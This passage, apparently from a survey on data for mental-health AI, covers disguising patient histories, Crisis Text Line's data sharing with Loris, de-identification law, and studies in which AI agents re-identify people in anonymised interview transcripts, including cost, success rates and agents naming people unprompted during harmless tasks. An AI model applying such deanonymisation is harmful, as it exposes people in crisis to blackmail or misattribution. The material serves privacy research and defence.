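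Anonpsy did not disguise every case well. One patient was convinced that he had Lyme disease despite repeated negative tests. The graph recorded the disease as part of his medical history, so Anonpsy preserved it, and two psychiatrists rated the result 3 because the illness was so distinctive. In a case of severe obsessive-compulsive disorder, the symptoms were so vivid that the altered version still brought the patient to mind, and changing his job and home could do little to prevent this.

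### Clinical detail against disguise

To check how much clinical content the rewrites kept, Lim and Kim asked the psychiatrists to diagnose another ten cases from each version. Their diagnoses matched the correct ones about equally well, with F1 scores of 0.72 for Anonpsy, 0.74 for the plain rewrite and 0.73 for the originals. They judged the correct diagnosis consistent with the text 90% of the time for Anonpsy and 96% for each of the others. With so few cases, a real loss of a few percentage points could easily go undetected.

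GPT-5 diagnosed all 90 cases, and its diagnoses suggest that some detail is lost. The table shows them alongside a computed score for how similar in meaning each version is to the original, where 1 means identical.

| Version | Similarity to original | Diagnosis score (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0.64–0.67 in two runs |
| Names and other direct identifiers masked | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Quick rewrite, one pass | 0.80 | 0.55 |
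| Careful rewrite, two passes | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Anonpsy | 0.72 | 0.57 |

Lim and Kim conclude that Anonpsy preserves diagnostic usability, because pairwise comparisons of the original, the careful rewrite and Anonpsy found no significant differences. However, their overall test across the three versions did find a difference (*p* < 0.001), and Anonpsy had the lowest average. More likely, Anonpsy gives up some clinical detail for a better disguise. The two plain rewrites are almost equally far from their originals, but their diagnosis scores are far apart, so careful instructions can preserve a good deal of detail without a graph.

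A rewritten history could get a perfect diagnosis score and still lose details that matter for safety behaviour. For example, it could omit the pilot's wish not to wake up and still describe a patient with depression. Anonpsy is designed to keep such symptoms, but Lim and Kim did not measure whether suicidal ideation, or the events that led up to it, remained after rewriting.

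## De-identified crisis conversations: Crisis Text Line

PsyDial, MentalChat16K and Anonpsy all replace part of what a real person said. Researchers who want crisis conversations as they unfolded have to get them from a service that keeps them, and few services keep more than Crisis Text Line. Trained volunteers at this American non-profit offer free support by text message at any hour, and mental health professionals supervise them live. Crisis Text Line (2026) reports that it has handled more than 12 million conversations in the United States since 2013.

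Crisis Text Line conversations are close to ideal for teaching safety behaviour, because people at risk write in their own words and a trained human decides how to respond. However, developers cannot simply download the conversations.

### From text messages to research data

Gong, Huang and colleagues at Columbia University (2026) studied 2,478 of these conversations in *EMPATH*. They were studying grief among Black texters, so they included only conversations that a volunteer had tagged as about grief and in which the texter had identified as Black or African American in an optional survey afterwards.

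The survey probably skews the sample, because someone who breaks off a conversation in distress is unlikely to fill in a form afterwards. Some of the most dangerous moments may therefore be missing, which could partly explain why seven in ten of the conversations ended on a positive emotion.

The researchers saw only de-identified conversations. They signed a data use agreement, a contract limiting how they could use the data, and ran every analysis on local computers, so no message went to a company such as OpenAI. They have not released the conversations. The excerpts in their paper are paraphrases, and the sample dialogue in its main diagram is invented.

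Working locally also limited their choice of models. Social work researchers read 100 of the conversations closely and drew up a list of 37 emotions. A small open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, then assigned one emotion to each of about 117,000 messages in the full set.

Nobody outside the project can check those labels. One texter wrote about feeling alone and hiding it from their children, and said only a son understood. The model labelled the message hopeful, with the son's understanding as the stated reason. Gong and colleagues describe this as a misreading of African American Language, a variety of English that many Black Americans use, and argue that such errors do not change the overall patterns. They may be right, but readers can't go through the messages and count the errors themselves. The team tested the model against the experts' own emotion labels for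 only 493 messages.

The restriction also rules out most uses in AI development, because other developers can't fine-tune a model on these conversations or turn them into test cases. Gong and colleagues had three commercial language models write crisis conversations for comparison, but kept all Crisis Text Line material out of the prompts, so none of it passed into the synthetic dialogues. Developers can still compare synthetic conversations with the study's description of real ones.

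That is a real loss, but a justified one, because nobody can recall a public dataset once others have copied it, even if someone later finds a way to identify the people in it.

### The Loris episode

Crisis Text Line was once less strict about who could use its conversations. For a time it shared them with Loris.ai, a company that made customer service software. The fullest account of that decision is *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective* (2022) by danah boyd, a technology researcher and founding board member who voted for it. According to boyd, the board reached the decision in small steps.

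The board first agreed to use texters' conversations to train volunteers, then used them to improve the program that identifies the most urgent incoming texters, and later opened them to academic researchers. Each step used one person's conversation to help somebody else. Many groups wanted to buy the data, and the board refused to sell it outright but still needed money. The founder proposed a business to teach companies' staff the skills volunteers learn. The board let the founder set up Loris as a separate for-profit company, and Crisis Text Line kept a significant share in it.

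Loris received controlled access to "scrubbed" conversations, on terms the board modelled on its agreements with researchers. According to Crisis Text Line's *On Mental Health, Data, and Why Your Privacy Matters*, its scrubbing program removes details including names, addresses, cities, zip codes, email addresses, phone numbers and social media handles. The BBC's *Mental health helpline ends data-sharing relationship* reports that Loris used the data to develop AI systems that help customer service agents understand sentiment in chats. Neither boyd nor Crisis Text Line says how many conversations Loris received.

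Texters had formally agreed to uses like this. When they first made contact, Crisis Text Line pointed them to its terms of service, which allowed it to use their data for other purposes. But boyd writes that she knew no one in crisis would read them, and that "A ToS is not consent." Texters could have their data deleted by sending a code word. Volunteers had learned to explain this to anyone who asked, but texters who did not know that a company might see their conversation had little reason to ask.

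Politico reported on the arrangement on 28 January 2022. Privacy experts, politicians and members of the public objected, according to Popular Science's *One of the biggest suicide prevention hotlines amends its data-sharing practices*. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, had supported sharing data scrubbed of identifying details with academics. But EPIC (2022) argued that commercial use of crisis messages was unethical no matter how well they were scrubbed. According to the petition *Ask Crisis Text Line to stop monetizing conversations as data*, the charity also had a financial interest in the company's success.

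Crisis Text Line replied that the data was "fully scrubbed and anonymized", that Loris was the only for-profit company to have received such data, and that the work would make customer support more humane. It also quoted EPIC, which had called the charity "a model steward of personal data". EPIC responded that the phrase came from a 2018 letter about sharing data with academics, as The Verge's *Crisis Text Line stops sharing conversation data with AI company* reported. The letter was based on a discussion with the charity, not a technical review, and EPIC and the charity had never discussed Loris.

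Most of this defence concerned whether anyone could identify a texter, and even that part was overstated. boyd acknowledges that re-identification might be possible after scrubbing, which is why the contracts forbade it. EPIC's objection would stand even if re-identification were impossible, because it concerned what people in crisis would expect a company to do with their words. That objection was easy to accept when the product was customer service software. A company building a safer crisis chatbot could say that its purpose is much closer to why people texted, but it would still be using their conversations without asking them.

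Within days, on 31 January, Crisis Text Line announced in *An Update on Data Privacy, Our Community and Our Service* that it had ended the data-sharing arrangement and asked Loris to delete the data. It also put a plain summary at the top of its terms and promised to work on how texters give consent. It said Loris had not accessed any data since the beginning of 2020. The BBC reported that a British helpline using the same software had been assured that none of its data had gone to Loris.

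In a later reply to critics, the charity's chief executive, Trujillo (2025), wrote that data ethics had evolved rapidly and that the organisation "quickly changed course". That description is generous, because by boyd's account the board froze the agreement after a change of leadership in 2020 and put off reconsidering the relationship until 2022. It ended the agreement only after the press coverage. According to boyd, the board was wrong to share the data, and she would have voted against creating Loris had she known what she knows now.

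Deleting the transcripts would not undo what Loris had already learned from them, because a trained model still works without its training data. Vice's *Crisis Text Line and the Silicon Valleyfication of Everything* noted that there had been no comment on whether Loris would keep selling products built with texters' data.

### What the current policy allows

Little in the current rules would prevent a similar arrangement. Crisis Text Line's *Privacy Policy*, last updated in July 2025, permits the charity to share non-identifiable data with third parties "for any reason". The policy describes a formal process with contracts for academic researchers, but no clause excludes AI developers or sets conditions for them. The charity's restraint therefore depends on its own decisions, which a future board could change.

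The policy also defines personally identifiable information narrowly, as data that can uniquely identify someone, such as a full name or home address. It defines anonymising a conversation as removing or replacing this information. Indirect identifiers don't clearly count as personally identifiable information under the policy, although the scrubbing program may catch some of them.

Texters can still ask for deletion, now by sending the word DELETE. Crisis Text Line keeps identifiable data for up to seven years and non-identifiable data indefinitely, and says it cannot take back anonymised data that it has already shared. Someone who texts at 15 and regrets it at 25 may therefore be unable to withdraw their words. The transcripts also include the volunteers' words, and under Crisis Text Line's *Volunteer Terms of Service & Privacy Policy*, the charity keeps a record of the conversations they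 take.

So far, the charity's public work on AI safety has drawn on its expertise. In August 2026 Crisis Text Line became a founding standards partner of the Youth AI Safety Institute, the group that tested ChatGPT's alerts for teenagers' parents. The charity will help write standards for how AI products respond to self-harm and suicidality, which are expected to be published in late 2026 or early 2027. The announcement refers to what the charity has learned from millions of conversations but doesn't mention sharing any of them. Applying those lessons is a sensible way to use private conversations without exposing them, though a written standard can't give a model thousands of examples to learn from.

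### When the law treats a transcript as anonymous

Words such as "scrubbed" and "anonymised" have no fixed legal meaning in a charity's privacy policy. The best-known American standard for de-identifying records comes from the health privacy rules under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA), which allow two methods.

One, known as safe harbor, is a checklist of 18 kinds of identifier that the organisation must remove for the patient and the patient's relatives, employers and household members. The list includes names, phone numbers, email addresses, dates other than the year, most places smaller than a state, and any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code. The organisation must also have no actual knowledge that what remains could identify the patient.

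That last item and the knowledge condition matter most for conversations. A program that searches for names and numbers would delete nothing from the remark by the island's only vet. But guidance from the US Department of Health and Human Services treats a unique occupation as an identifying characteristic, and gives the example of a patient recorded as the current president of a state university. To meet the standard, someone would have to notice that the vet's job is just as revealing.

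The other route is expert determination, in which a person with suitable statistical knowledge must conclude and document that there is only a very small risk that the expected recipient could identify anyone, even by combining the record with other available information. Because this test depends on the recipient, an expert could approve a set of transcripts for a university team under contract but reject the same set for public release. Expert determination suits conversations better than a checklist does, but its reliability depends on the expert's judgement.

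Many services that hold crisis conversations fall outside these rules. HIPAA covers health insurers, claims clearing houses, care providers that handle transactions such as insurance claims electronically, and the firms that handle patient data for any of them. It generally would not cover a text line that bills nobody, or most chatbots and wellness apps that people use on their own. Crisis Text Line does not mention HIPAA in its policy, and says that as a non-profit it is exempt from the American law on children's online privacy.

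Once a record passes either de-identification test, HIPAA no longer restricts what even a hospital does with it. The hospital could license de-identified therapy transcripts to a chatbot company without asking patients, and EPIC's objection to Loris would apply equally.

European law sets a different threshold. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), data is pseudonymised if nobody can attribute it to a person without additional information, such as a key linking codes to names, which the organisation keeps separately and securely. Pseudonymised data can still be personal data, which the law protects. Data is anonymous only if nobody can identify the person by any means reasonably likely to be used, given the cost, time and technology available. The GDPR has no checklist for this, and a transcript that is anonymous today may become identifiable as search tools improve.

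In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in *EDPS v SRB*, that pseudonymised data can be personal data for the organisation that holds the key but not for a recipient that has no realistic way to identify anyone. If European rules applied to Crisis Text Line's American service, then for as long as it kept the original transcripts, the scrubbed copies might well count as personal data for Crisis Text Line, even if they were anonymous to a researcher at Columbia.

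### Other collections of real conversations

Researchers have also studied real conversations from commercial platforms, a publisher's archive and a helpline in Lebanon. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Estimate Clinically Relevant Psychological Constructs* (Abdou, Sahi and colleagues, 2025) analysed text-message therapy from Talkspace, an online therapy company. *Preprocessing Large-Scale Conversational Datasets* (Mor Naim, Sadeh-Sharvit and colleagues, 2025) used sessions from 50 American treatment programmes, which Eleos Health had recorded and automatically transcribed for a service that helps therapists write their notes.

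Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using Large Language Model–Based Assessments*, used transcripts from Alexander Street, an academic source of counselling materials. Ma, El Hachem and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls*, worked with Embrace, which runs Lebanon's national suicide prevention line.

| Collection | What the speakers agreed to | Who can use it |
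|---|---|---|
| Crisis Text Line: 2,478 conversations | Terms of service | Researchers the charity approves, under contract |
| Talkspace: messages from 3,727 clients and 1,359 therapists | Terms of service that included research use | Researchers with a data use agreement |
| Eleos: 22,337 sessions | Clients and therapists gave informed consent to the company's secondary research and could opt out | The company and researchers working with it |
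| Alexander Street: 1,610 sessions with 37 clients | The study's ethics statement does not say | Licensed users, for non-commercial purposes |
| Embrace: 383 calls | The study describes ethical approval but no consent from callers | The research team, which received only redacted text |

Eleos has the clearest consent of the five, since both speakers agreed to secondary research and either could refuse to have a session processed. Its consent may still have gaps, because automatic recording can pick up hallway conversations between people who never consented. Talkspace relied on its terms of service, as Crisis Text Line does, but a person signing up for weeks of therapy is better placed to read them than someone texting in a crisis.

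An ethics board's decision is a poor guide to what clients wanted. Princeton's board decided that the Talkspace study was not human subjects research, and Chen, Jin and colleagues reached the same conclusion about theirs because they had no access to identifiers. Removing the identifiers meant that the studies did not need a full ethical review. This is uncomfortable for data like the Alexander Street transcripts, which follow HIPAA rules but average more than 40 sessions per client. Someone who talks for that long will mention many indirect identifiers.

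Researchers also differ over whether transcripts can leave their own computers. Abdou and colleagues kept the messages and the model in a secure local setting, as the Columbia team did. Mor Naim and colleagues sent transcripts to Anthropic's Claude through Amazon's cloud service, which they chose because it would not store the text or train on it. Chen, Jin and colleagues used an OpenAI model on the understanding that the company would not train on what they sent.

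The Embrace helpline never let its call recordings leave the organisation, because a voice identifies the speaker and this can't be edited out. Programs running on its premises transcribed the calls and removed the names of people, places and organisations before Ma and colleagues received the text.

This was enough to train a risk detector. Embrace's operators had already assessed callers with a standard questionnaire, and the researchers used those assessments as training labels. They fine-tuned a version of Llama on English translations of the calls, then tested it on 60 unseen calls. In 18 of these, the operator had recorded thoughts of suicide that involved a method, an intention or a plan. The model found 16 of the 18, up from 11 before fine-tuning, and raised six false alarms both times. With only 18 such calls, the true detection rate could be from about 67% to 97%, and any mistakes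 the operators made are also in the labels. The gain came from real conversations that no outside developer could have used. Ma and colleagues have published their code, so another helpline could repeat the work on its own calls without sending recordings to anyone.

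## Identifying people in anonymised transcripts: Anthropic's published interviews

Crisis Text Line's contracts banned re-identification because scrubbing might not prevent it. The clearest evidence of how feasible re-identification has become comes from interviews about work that Anthropic published in December 2025. Research teams have since tried to identify the interviewees using AI agents, which are language models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as web search.

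These were research interviews, so only some of the findings carry over to therapy. Interviewers and therapists both ask follow-up questions, and people gradually reveal themselves as they answer. But the easiest interviewees to identify were scientists describing published research, which anyone can look up, while few people's panic attacks or quarrels with a parent leave a public record. A stranger would therefore probably identify a smaller share of therapy clients, though a former partner or colleague might recognise the story without searching. Therapy transcripts also contain far more information that could harm the speaker.

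### The interviews and the matches

Anthropic recruited 1,250 people through crowdworking platforms: 1,000 from the general workforce, 125 scientists and 125 people in creative jobs (*Introducing Anthropic Interviewer*, 2025). Claude interviewed each person for 10 to 15 minutes about using AI at work. All consented to the public release of their transcripts. Anthropic redacted some details before release but did not specify which in its announcement.

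*Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) reported the first test. Of the 125 scientists, 24 had discussed specific published work. Li used widely available models with web search to match six of these interviews to the publication, and checked all six matches by hand. Some of the matched publications were theses, which identify the interviewee because they have a single author, while a paper with several authors only narrows the choice. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

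Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, used an agent to try to identify 33 of the scientists. It named 11 people, and the researchers judged nine of the names correct. Wen and Li (2026), in *AGENTDOXX*, ran agents on all 1,250 interviews and counted a match only if at least three of four runs named the same person. They found 43 matches, or 3.4% of the interviews, and scientists were easier to identify than the other groups.

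None of the teams could check their matches against a list of real names. Li's matches are the most convincing, because the transcripts and publications agreed on methods, timelines and the make-up of the research team. The 43 matches are less certain, since an agent can make the same mistake four times. The counts could also be too low. In a seventh case, Li found papers by what looked like the right group but not the project itself, which was probably still under review. That interviewee will be easier to identify once the project is published.

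### How Anthropic responded

Li wrote to Anthropic the day after the release, suggesting that it take the dataset down, at least temporarily, and ask the participants for consent again. Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and that it had advised them not to share identifying information if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". It then amended the dataset's description to say that the consent covered raw transcripts, but had taken no further action by 8 January 2026.

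In Northeastern University's *Anthropic's 'anonymous' interviews cracked by professor with an LLM* (2026), a spokesperson said that Anthropic follows rigorous de-identification protocols in research where people expect anonymity. But the interviewer had assured the general workforce group that nobody would personally attribute their answers to them. Someone who agreed to publication on those terms could reasonably expect not to be named.

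Anthropic says it may publish de-identified responses from interviews since 23 March 2026, consistent with the choices participants make during the session. It does not present this as a reaction to Li's findings.

A therapy service could not defend itself as Anthropic did, because an interviewee can talk about AI without naming a research project, but a therapist has little to work with if a client leaves out their job, family and recent history.

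### AgentDoxx: a test with known answers

To measure success properly, Wen and Li needed transcripts whose subjects they could already identify. They took 822 people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit forum where users answer questions about their lives, and collected facts from the web pages these people had linked to. A language model then wrote a fictional interview with each person, modelled on Anthropic's, and the researchers removed direct identifiers. Human readers could not tell these interviews from real ones.

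Wen and Li tested 15 language model configurations. The five best each identified 47–48% of the people, and two of those five were open-weight, so no company could monitor their use. Three open-weight models identified 15–28% without web access, using only what they had learned in training.

The models' confidence ratings were also a good guide to which names were correct. For the six strongest configurations with web search, 18–45% of all proposed names were correct, compared with 89–97% of those marked high-confidence. Someone with thousands of transcripts could therefore discard the lower-confidence names and keep a short list that was mostly right.

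Wen and Li acknowledge that these rates do not apply to the public at large, because everyone in the test had chosen to put their identity online. The rates also varied by occupation. On average, a configuration confidently and correctly named 51% of the professors but only 6% of the actors. A professor's position and publications are easy to look up and point to one person, whereas a film credit is shared with a large cast.

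### Why removing names is insufficient

Most de-identification software looks for names, places, dates and similar items, and it has improved a great deal. *Automatic end-to-end De-identification* (Yogarajan, Pfahringer and Mayo, 2019) describes 95% accuracy as the accepted rule of thumb, and several programs in its review exceeded that. But mental health records are harder to de-identify because they are full of past homes, jobs, children's ages, hobbies and pets' names. One program had an F1 score of 0.98 on the records of diabetic patients and 0.96 on psychiatric intake records.

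Scores can also drop sharply on unfamiliar text. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a trained detector that found only 39% of the names in a set of nursing notes, while simpler dictionary tools found 97%. Other high scores are for a narrow task. *Morpheus* (2026) discusses a language model that removed 99.2% of the identifying characters from German clinical letters, but its targets were only the patient's name, date of birth, number and address, not clinicians' names or dates of care.

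Even a very good program will often miss an identifying mention in a long transcript. If it catches each mention with probability *r*, independently of the others, it catches all *n* mentions with probability *rⁿ*. With a 98% catch rate and 40 mentions, that probability is about 45%, so more than half of such transcripts would still contain at least one identifier.

| Share of mentions caught | One session, 40 mentions | Twelve sessions, 480 mentions |
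|---|---|---|
| 95% | 13% fully cleaned | Almost none |
| 98% | 45% | 0.006% |
| 99.9% | 96% | 62% |

Real errors are correlated. A program that misses an unusual surname once will probably miss it every time, so more transcripts would be free of leaks than the table shows, and the rest would leak the same name repeatedly. A single leak may also be harmless if it is only a common first name.

Removing every name from a transcript still leaves indirect identifiers. An invented client in a city of a million people might mention that she is a paramedic, has twins, and moved back from abroad last year. If one person in 1,000 is a paramedic, one in 50 has twins and one in 20 recently returned from abroad, and these facts are unrelated, then 1,000,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/50 × 1/20 = 1 person fits all three.

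Wen and Li's results show the same problem. They ran Presidio, a widely used tool from Microsoft, on 143 transcripts that at least one model had already identified. The average identification rate across 12 configurations fell from 75% to 62%, and at least one configuration still identified 85% of the people. Presidio changed only 0.42% of the characters, because people were identifiable from ordinary wording, such as a role mentioned alongside a project and a period of time. For this reason, Lim and Kim's Anonpsy rewrites a patient's life story.

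### Why a long course of therapy is worse

Each therapy session adds details that someone could combine to identify the client. Lermen and colleagues tested how the amount of detail affects identification, using 9,781 Reddit users who discussed films in more than one community. They split each user's posts into two anonymous profiles and had a system of language models match the profiles using only the users' opinions of films. When set so that 90% of its matches were correct, the system matched 3.1% of users whose two profiles had one film in common and 48.1% of those with ten or more. A course of therapy covers much more than taste in films, and much of it is more private.

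A gap in time between two texts gives little protection. In another of their tests, the system compared comments that Reddit users had written before and after a gap of a year, and matched about a third of the users at 99% precision. The way people talk about their lives is also fairly stable. In *From Word Sequences to Behavioral Sequences*, Ganesan, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to estimate symptoms of post-traumatic stress from 238 people's spoken diaries. For people whose earlier diaries were in the training data, its estimates of their average severity on later days correlated at 0.96 with the true averages. For people who were not in the training data, the correlation was 0.45. The difference suggests that the model had picked up something personal in how each person in the training data talked, although the study did not test re-identification.

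*Scaling Therapy Supervision* (2026), a project on using language models to assess therapists, de-identified its therapy sessions with Presidio. A single session averages about 180 turns, while each AgentDoxx interview has eight questions and answers.

### What better disguises cost

Stronger anonymisation methods exist, and Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-identification*, measured how much they reduce the usefulness of transcripts. They took 53 of Anthropic's real interviews that agents had traced to one person or a small group, anonymised each one in several ways, and had three agents try to re-identify the interviewees. To measure usefulness, they compiled 4,758 pairs, each linking a fact about an interviewee's background to something that person had said, and checked how many a reader could still recover from the anonymised transcripts.

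Their own method, AURA, finds the details that could identify a particular speaker. It then masks them, generates several sets of replacements and keeps the version that reveals least about the speaker's identity.

| Defence | People identified, out of 53 (range across three agents) | Useful information kept |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite by a language model, detailed instructions | 23–33 | 96.5% |
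| One rewrite by a language model, brief instructions | 11–18 | 87.0% |
| Repeated rewriting against a simulated attacker | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| AURA, details chosen for each speaker | 0–7 | 72.0–76.1% |

The detailed instructions protected interviewees less well than the brief ones, probably because they also told the model what to preserve. AURA had the best balance between protecting privacy and preserving content. It kept 96–98% of what interviewees said about their use of AI, and most of what it lost was the connection between that use and who they were.

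That trade-off works well for a study of AI at work but less well for crisis conversations, where a person's circumstances are often the reason for the crisis. AURA also uses a model with web search to decide which details are risky. A clinic that did this would send clues about its clients to a search engine before disguising anything.

Wen and Li tried replacing true details with plausible false ones. This cut the average success rate from 75% to 34%, but at least one configuration still identified 99 of the 143 people. Some models detected the contradictions but treated them as transcription errors. False details could also make a conversation unsuitable for training. If "my husband works nights" becomes "my husband is away until June", the client is alone for much longer, and a good reply would have to take that into account.

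### When a model or synthetic corpus repeats its source

A developer who keeps the transcripts private can still expose parts of them by releasing a model that has memorised those parts. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to diagnose disease using 10,000 inpatient records from Yale New Haven Health System. The models became more accurate but also reproduced 3,192 pieces of information that HIPAA protects. Of 200 outputs reviewed manually, 98 contained other potentially sensitive material, such as family relationships and diagnoses.

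Memorisation was worse in larger models and with longer inputs, so a stranger asking a short question would probably extract less memorised text. Still, the study is a warning against publishing a model fine-tuned on raw therapy transcripts.

Membership inference is a subtler leak: working out whether a particular text was in a model's training data. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, detected 14.0% of training texts while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of others, compared with 1.8% detected by the previous best method. *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (2025) found only a small leak in a model that answers questions about health records. If a model's training data came entirely from a crisis line, membership alone would reveal that someone had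 contacted it. But whoever runs the test must already have the text, so the danger comes mostly from people close to the client.

Synthetic dialogues can leak more directly, because a model that writes a dialogue from a real case has the case in its prompt and can copy details without having memorised them. In a mild example, PsyDial's invented client explained a belief that the real client had held. Developers can search a corpus for long runs of words that also occur in the source, but this misses paraphrases. Li, Qian and colleagues found up to twice as many possible cases of memorisation in models trained on medical texts when they looked for near-copies as well as exact copies.

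### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much anyone can learn about one person from the output of a computation. Let *M* be a procedure with some randomness in it, such as training a model, and let *D* and *D*′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's data. *M* is *ε*-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible outputs,

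Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ exp(*ε*) × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*].

Adding or removing one person can multiply the probability of any result by at most exp(*ε*), which is about 2.718 to the power *ε*. At *ε* = 0.1 this factor is about 1.1, so the output reveals almost nothing about whether that person took part. At *ε* = 1 it is about 2.7, and at *ε* = 10 it is about 22,000, so the formal guarantee is very weak. The limit holds whatever else an attacker knows and however good AI agents become, which is a guarantee that none of the disguises in the table can offer.

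Li, Wen and Li also tested DP-MLM, a differentially private program that rewrites a text word by word with some randomness, on the 53 interviews. At *ε* = 10, no agent identified anyone, but the text kept none of the useful information. At *ε* = 140, the text kept 59.3% of the useful information, and the agents identified between four and ten people. AURA kept more of the information than DP-MLM did at *ε* = 140, and the agents identified fewer people.

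Even at *ε* = 10, the interviews were safe mainly because DP-MLM had ruined the text, not because of its formal privacy guarantee. That guarantee covers one word at a time, and the privacy losses add up over a text. For a transcript of 1,000 words, the guarantee for the whole could be as weak as *ε* = 10,000, which is meaningless.

Differential privacy makes more sense during training. The developer limits how much any one record can influence the model and adds random noise. Any synthetic dialogues that the model then writes without seeing the records again have the same privacy guarantee. For therapy, the guarantee has to cover all of a client's sessions together, because protecting each one separately would leave a long course of treatment exposed. Because the method prevents a model from learning much from any few people's records, it also limits what the model can learn about responding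 safely to unusual crises, which appear in only a few people's records.

### How likely an attack is

Researchers who hold real transcripts could reply that this has little to do with them, because their data sits on secure computers under contract and nobody has much reason to identify a stranger in therapy.

Controlled access helps because an agent cannot identify anyone from a transcript it never receives. The Columbia team that studied Crisis Text Line conversations, for example, kept every message on local computers. But access controls do not help once someone publishes a model trained on the data, and they can fail if researchers give transcripts to an agent with web access. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found that agents sometimes identified people during harmless tasks without being asked, so a researcher who requests only a summary could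 also receive a person's name.

Telling a model not to identify anyone can reduce this risk but not remove it, and someone who wanted the name would leave that instruction out. When Wen and Li included it, their models' average success rate fell from 75% to 22%. But in 37% of the cases where a model named nobody, the person's name had already turned up in its search results.

Low motivation is a weaker defence than it was when identifying one person took a skilled investigator hours. At Li's price, an attempt on all 1,250 interviews would cost less than $625, so an attacker could try them all without having a particular person in mind. The lower cost also makes it harder for a transcript to count as anonymous under European law. Some people do have a motive, such as a blackmailer, an abusive former partner or the other side in a custody dispute.

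Wrong answers can do harm too. When the right name appeared in AgentDoxx's search results but the model chose another answer, it named another specific person 82% of the time. With a crisis transcript, that mistake could attribute one person's suicidal thoughts to someone who had never contacted the service.

The practical risk is probably small for real transcripts used under contract on secure computers. Public release is much harder to defend. If agents could identify 1% of the people in a public set of 10,000 crisis conversations, they would expose 100 people.

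## How synthetic conversations differ from real ones: a comparison of ten datasets

Real transcripts are hard to publish safely, so developers have good reason to use synthetic conversations. A synthetic client can sound convincing in every message, yet cheer up too early or for reasons unrelated to the counsellor's replies. A reviewer who checks messages one at a time would miss this kind of distribution shift.

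In *Right Destination, Wrong Journey*, Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared synthetic and real conversations across ten datasets. Several of them had also worked on the Columbia study of Crisis Text Line conversations. They conclude that synthetic clients often finish in a plausible emotional state but reach it in an unrealistic way. Only one of the ten datasets is fully real, so some parts of this conclusion are much better supported than others.

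### The ten datasets

| Dataset | Who wrote the conversations | Conversations | Average messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESConv | Crowdworkers on both sides | 1,300 | 29.5 |
| AnnoMI | People performing demonstrations for training videos | 133 | 72.9 |
| PsyDial | Real counsellors, edited; GPT-4o as the clients | 2,382 | 75.6 |
| CACTUS (sample) | GPT-4o, as a script | 2,173 | 30.5 |
| PsychEval | GPT-5, as a script based on clinical case reports | 2,798 | 49.1 |
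| SimPsyDial | Two instances of GPT-4 | 1,000 | 25.9 |
| PsyChain | Several models working in a chain | 1,047 | 37.0 |
| Zero-shot | One model, as a script | 1,200 | 86.6 |
| Dual Agent | Two models taking turns | 190 | 46.2 |
| Baseline | Both of these methods, with no set topic or length | 660 | 47.6 |

ESConv is the dataset of real conversations. To build it, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021, *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems*) paid crowdworkers to chat by text in pairs, one describing a personal problem and the other offering support. Of 5,449 people who applied to be supporters, 425 passed the training. The problems included depression, job worries, break-ups, difficulties with friends and academic pressure. About three-quarters of the conversations concerned a problem the person had at the time.

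Gong and colleagues generated the last three datasets themselves, using GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They prompted the models for crisis chats in which the client is slow to open up and sceptical of suggestions. In most analyses they split Baseline by method, which makes eight synthetic sets in all.

### From a message to a distress score

A language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, assigned each message one of 38 emotion labels. A published word list rates how pleasant each label is from 0 to 1, which is called its valence. Distress is 1 minus the valence. The message "I've let everyone down" might get the label "worthlessness", which has a valence of 0.04 and therefore a distress score of 0.96. If the client later writes "That helps, thank you", the label "gratitude" would lower the score to 0.08. A client counts as recovered in any message that scores 0.33 or less.

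These scores depend heavily on the labelling. Gong and colleagues compared Luna's labels for 705 ESConv messages with those of two other models and found kappas of 0.64 and 0.68, but models can agree with one another and still mislabel messages. In *EMPATH*, the Crisis Text Line study, Gong and colleagues compared a much smaller model with human experts. In the set-up they used for their main results, the model chose the experts' exact label for only 30% of messages. Many of its mistakes were between neighbouring labels, such as "hopeless" and "worthlessness", and these mistakes hardly affect the distress score.

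The amount of context has a larger effect. The *EMPATH* model classified 63.7% of texters as ending on a positive emotion when it was given the preceding messages, but 37.6% when it was given each message alone. Datasets can still be compared if the labelling errors are similar in all of them, but the percentages are not reliable measures of how people felt.

### How clients recover

In ESConv, 95.2% of conversations began with a negative emotion and 67.3% ended with a positive one. Among the synthetic sets, positive endings ranged from 7.2% in the two-model half of Baseline to 88.2% in PsyChain. The synthetic clients tend to do what their prompts encourage, rather than all being too cheerful or too gloomy. Gong and colleagues told their simulated clients to stay with their doubts, and in the two-model conversations many never got past them. PsychEval's prompts specified that emotions should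 not improve steadily, and its clients switched between positive, negative and neutral more often than ESConv's did.

The timing of recovery also differs. On average, ESConv clients first reached a recovered state just over halfway through the conversation and stayed in it for about half of their remaining messages. About half of their fall in distress came in the last fifth of the conversation. SimPsyDial clients turned positive earlier. Zero-shot clients turned positive much later, and their prompt told the model to start wrapping up only after message 60.

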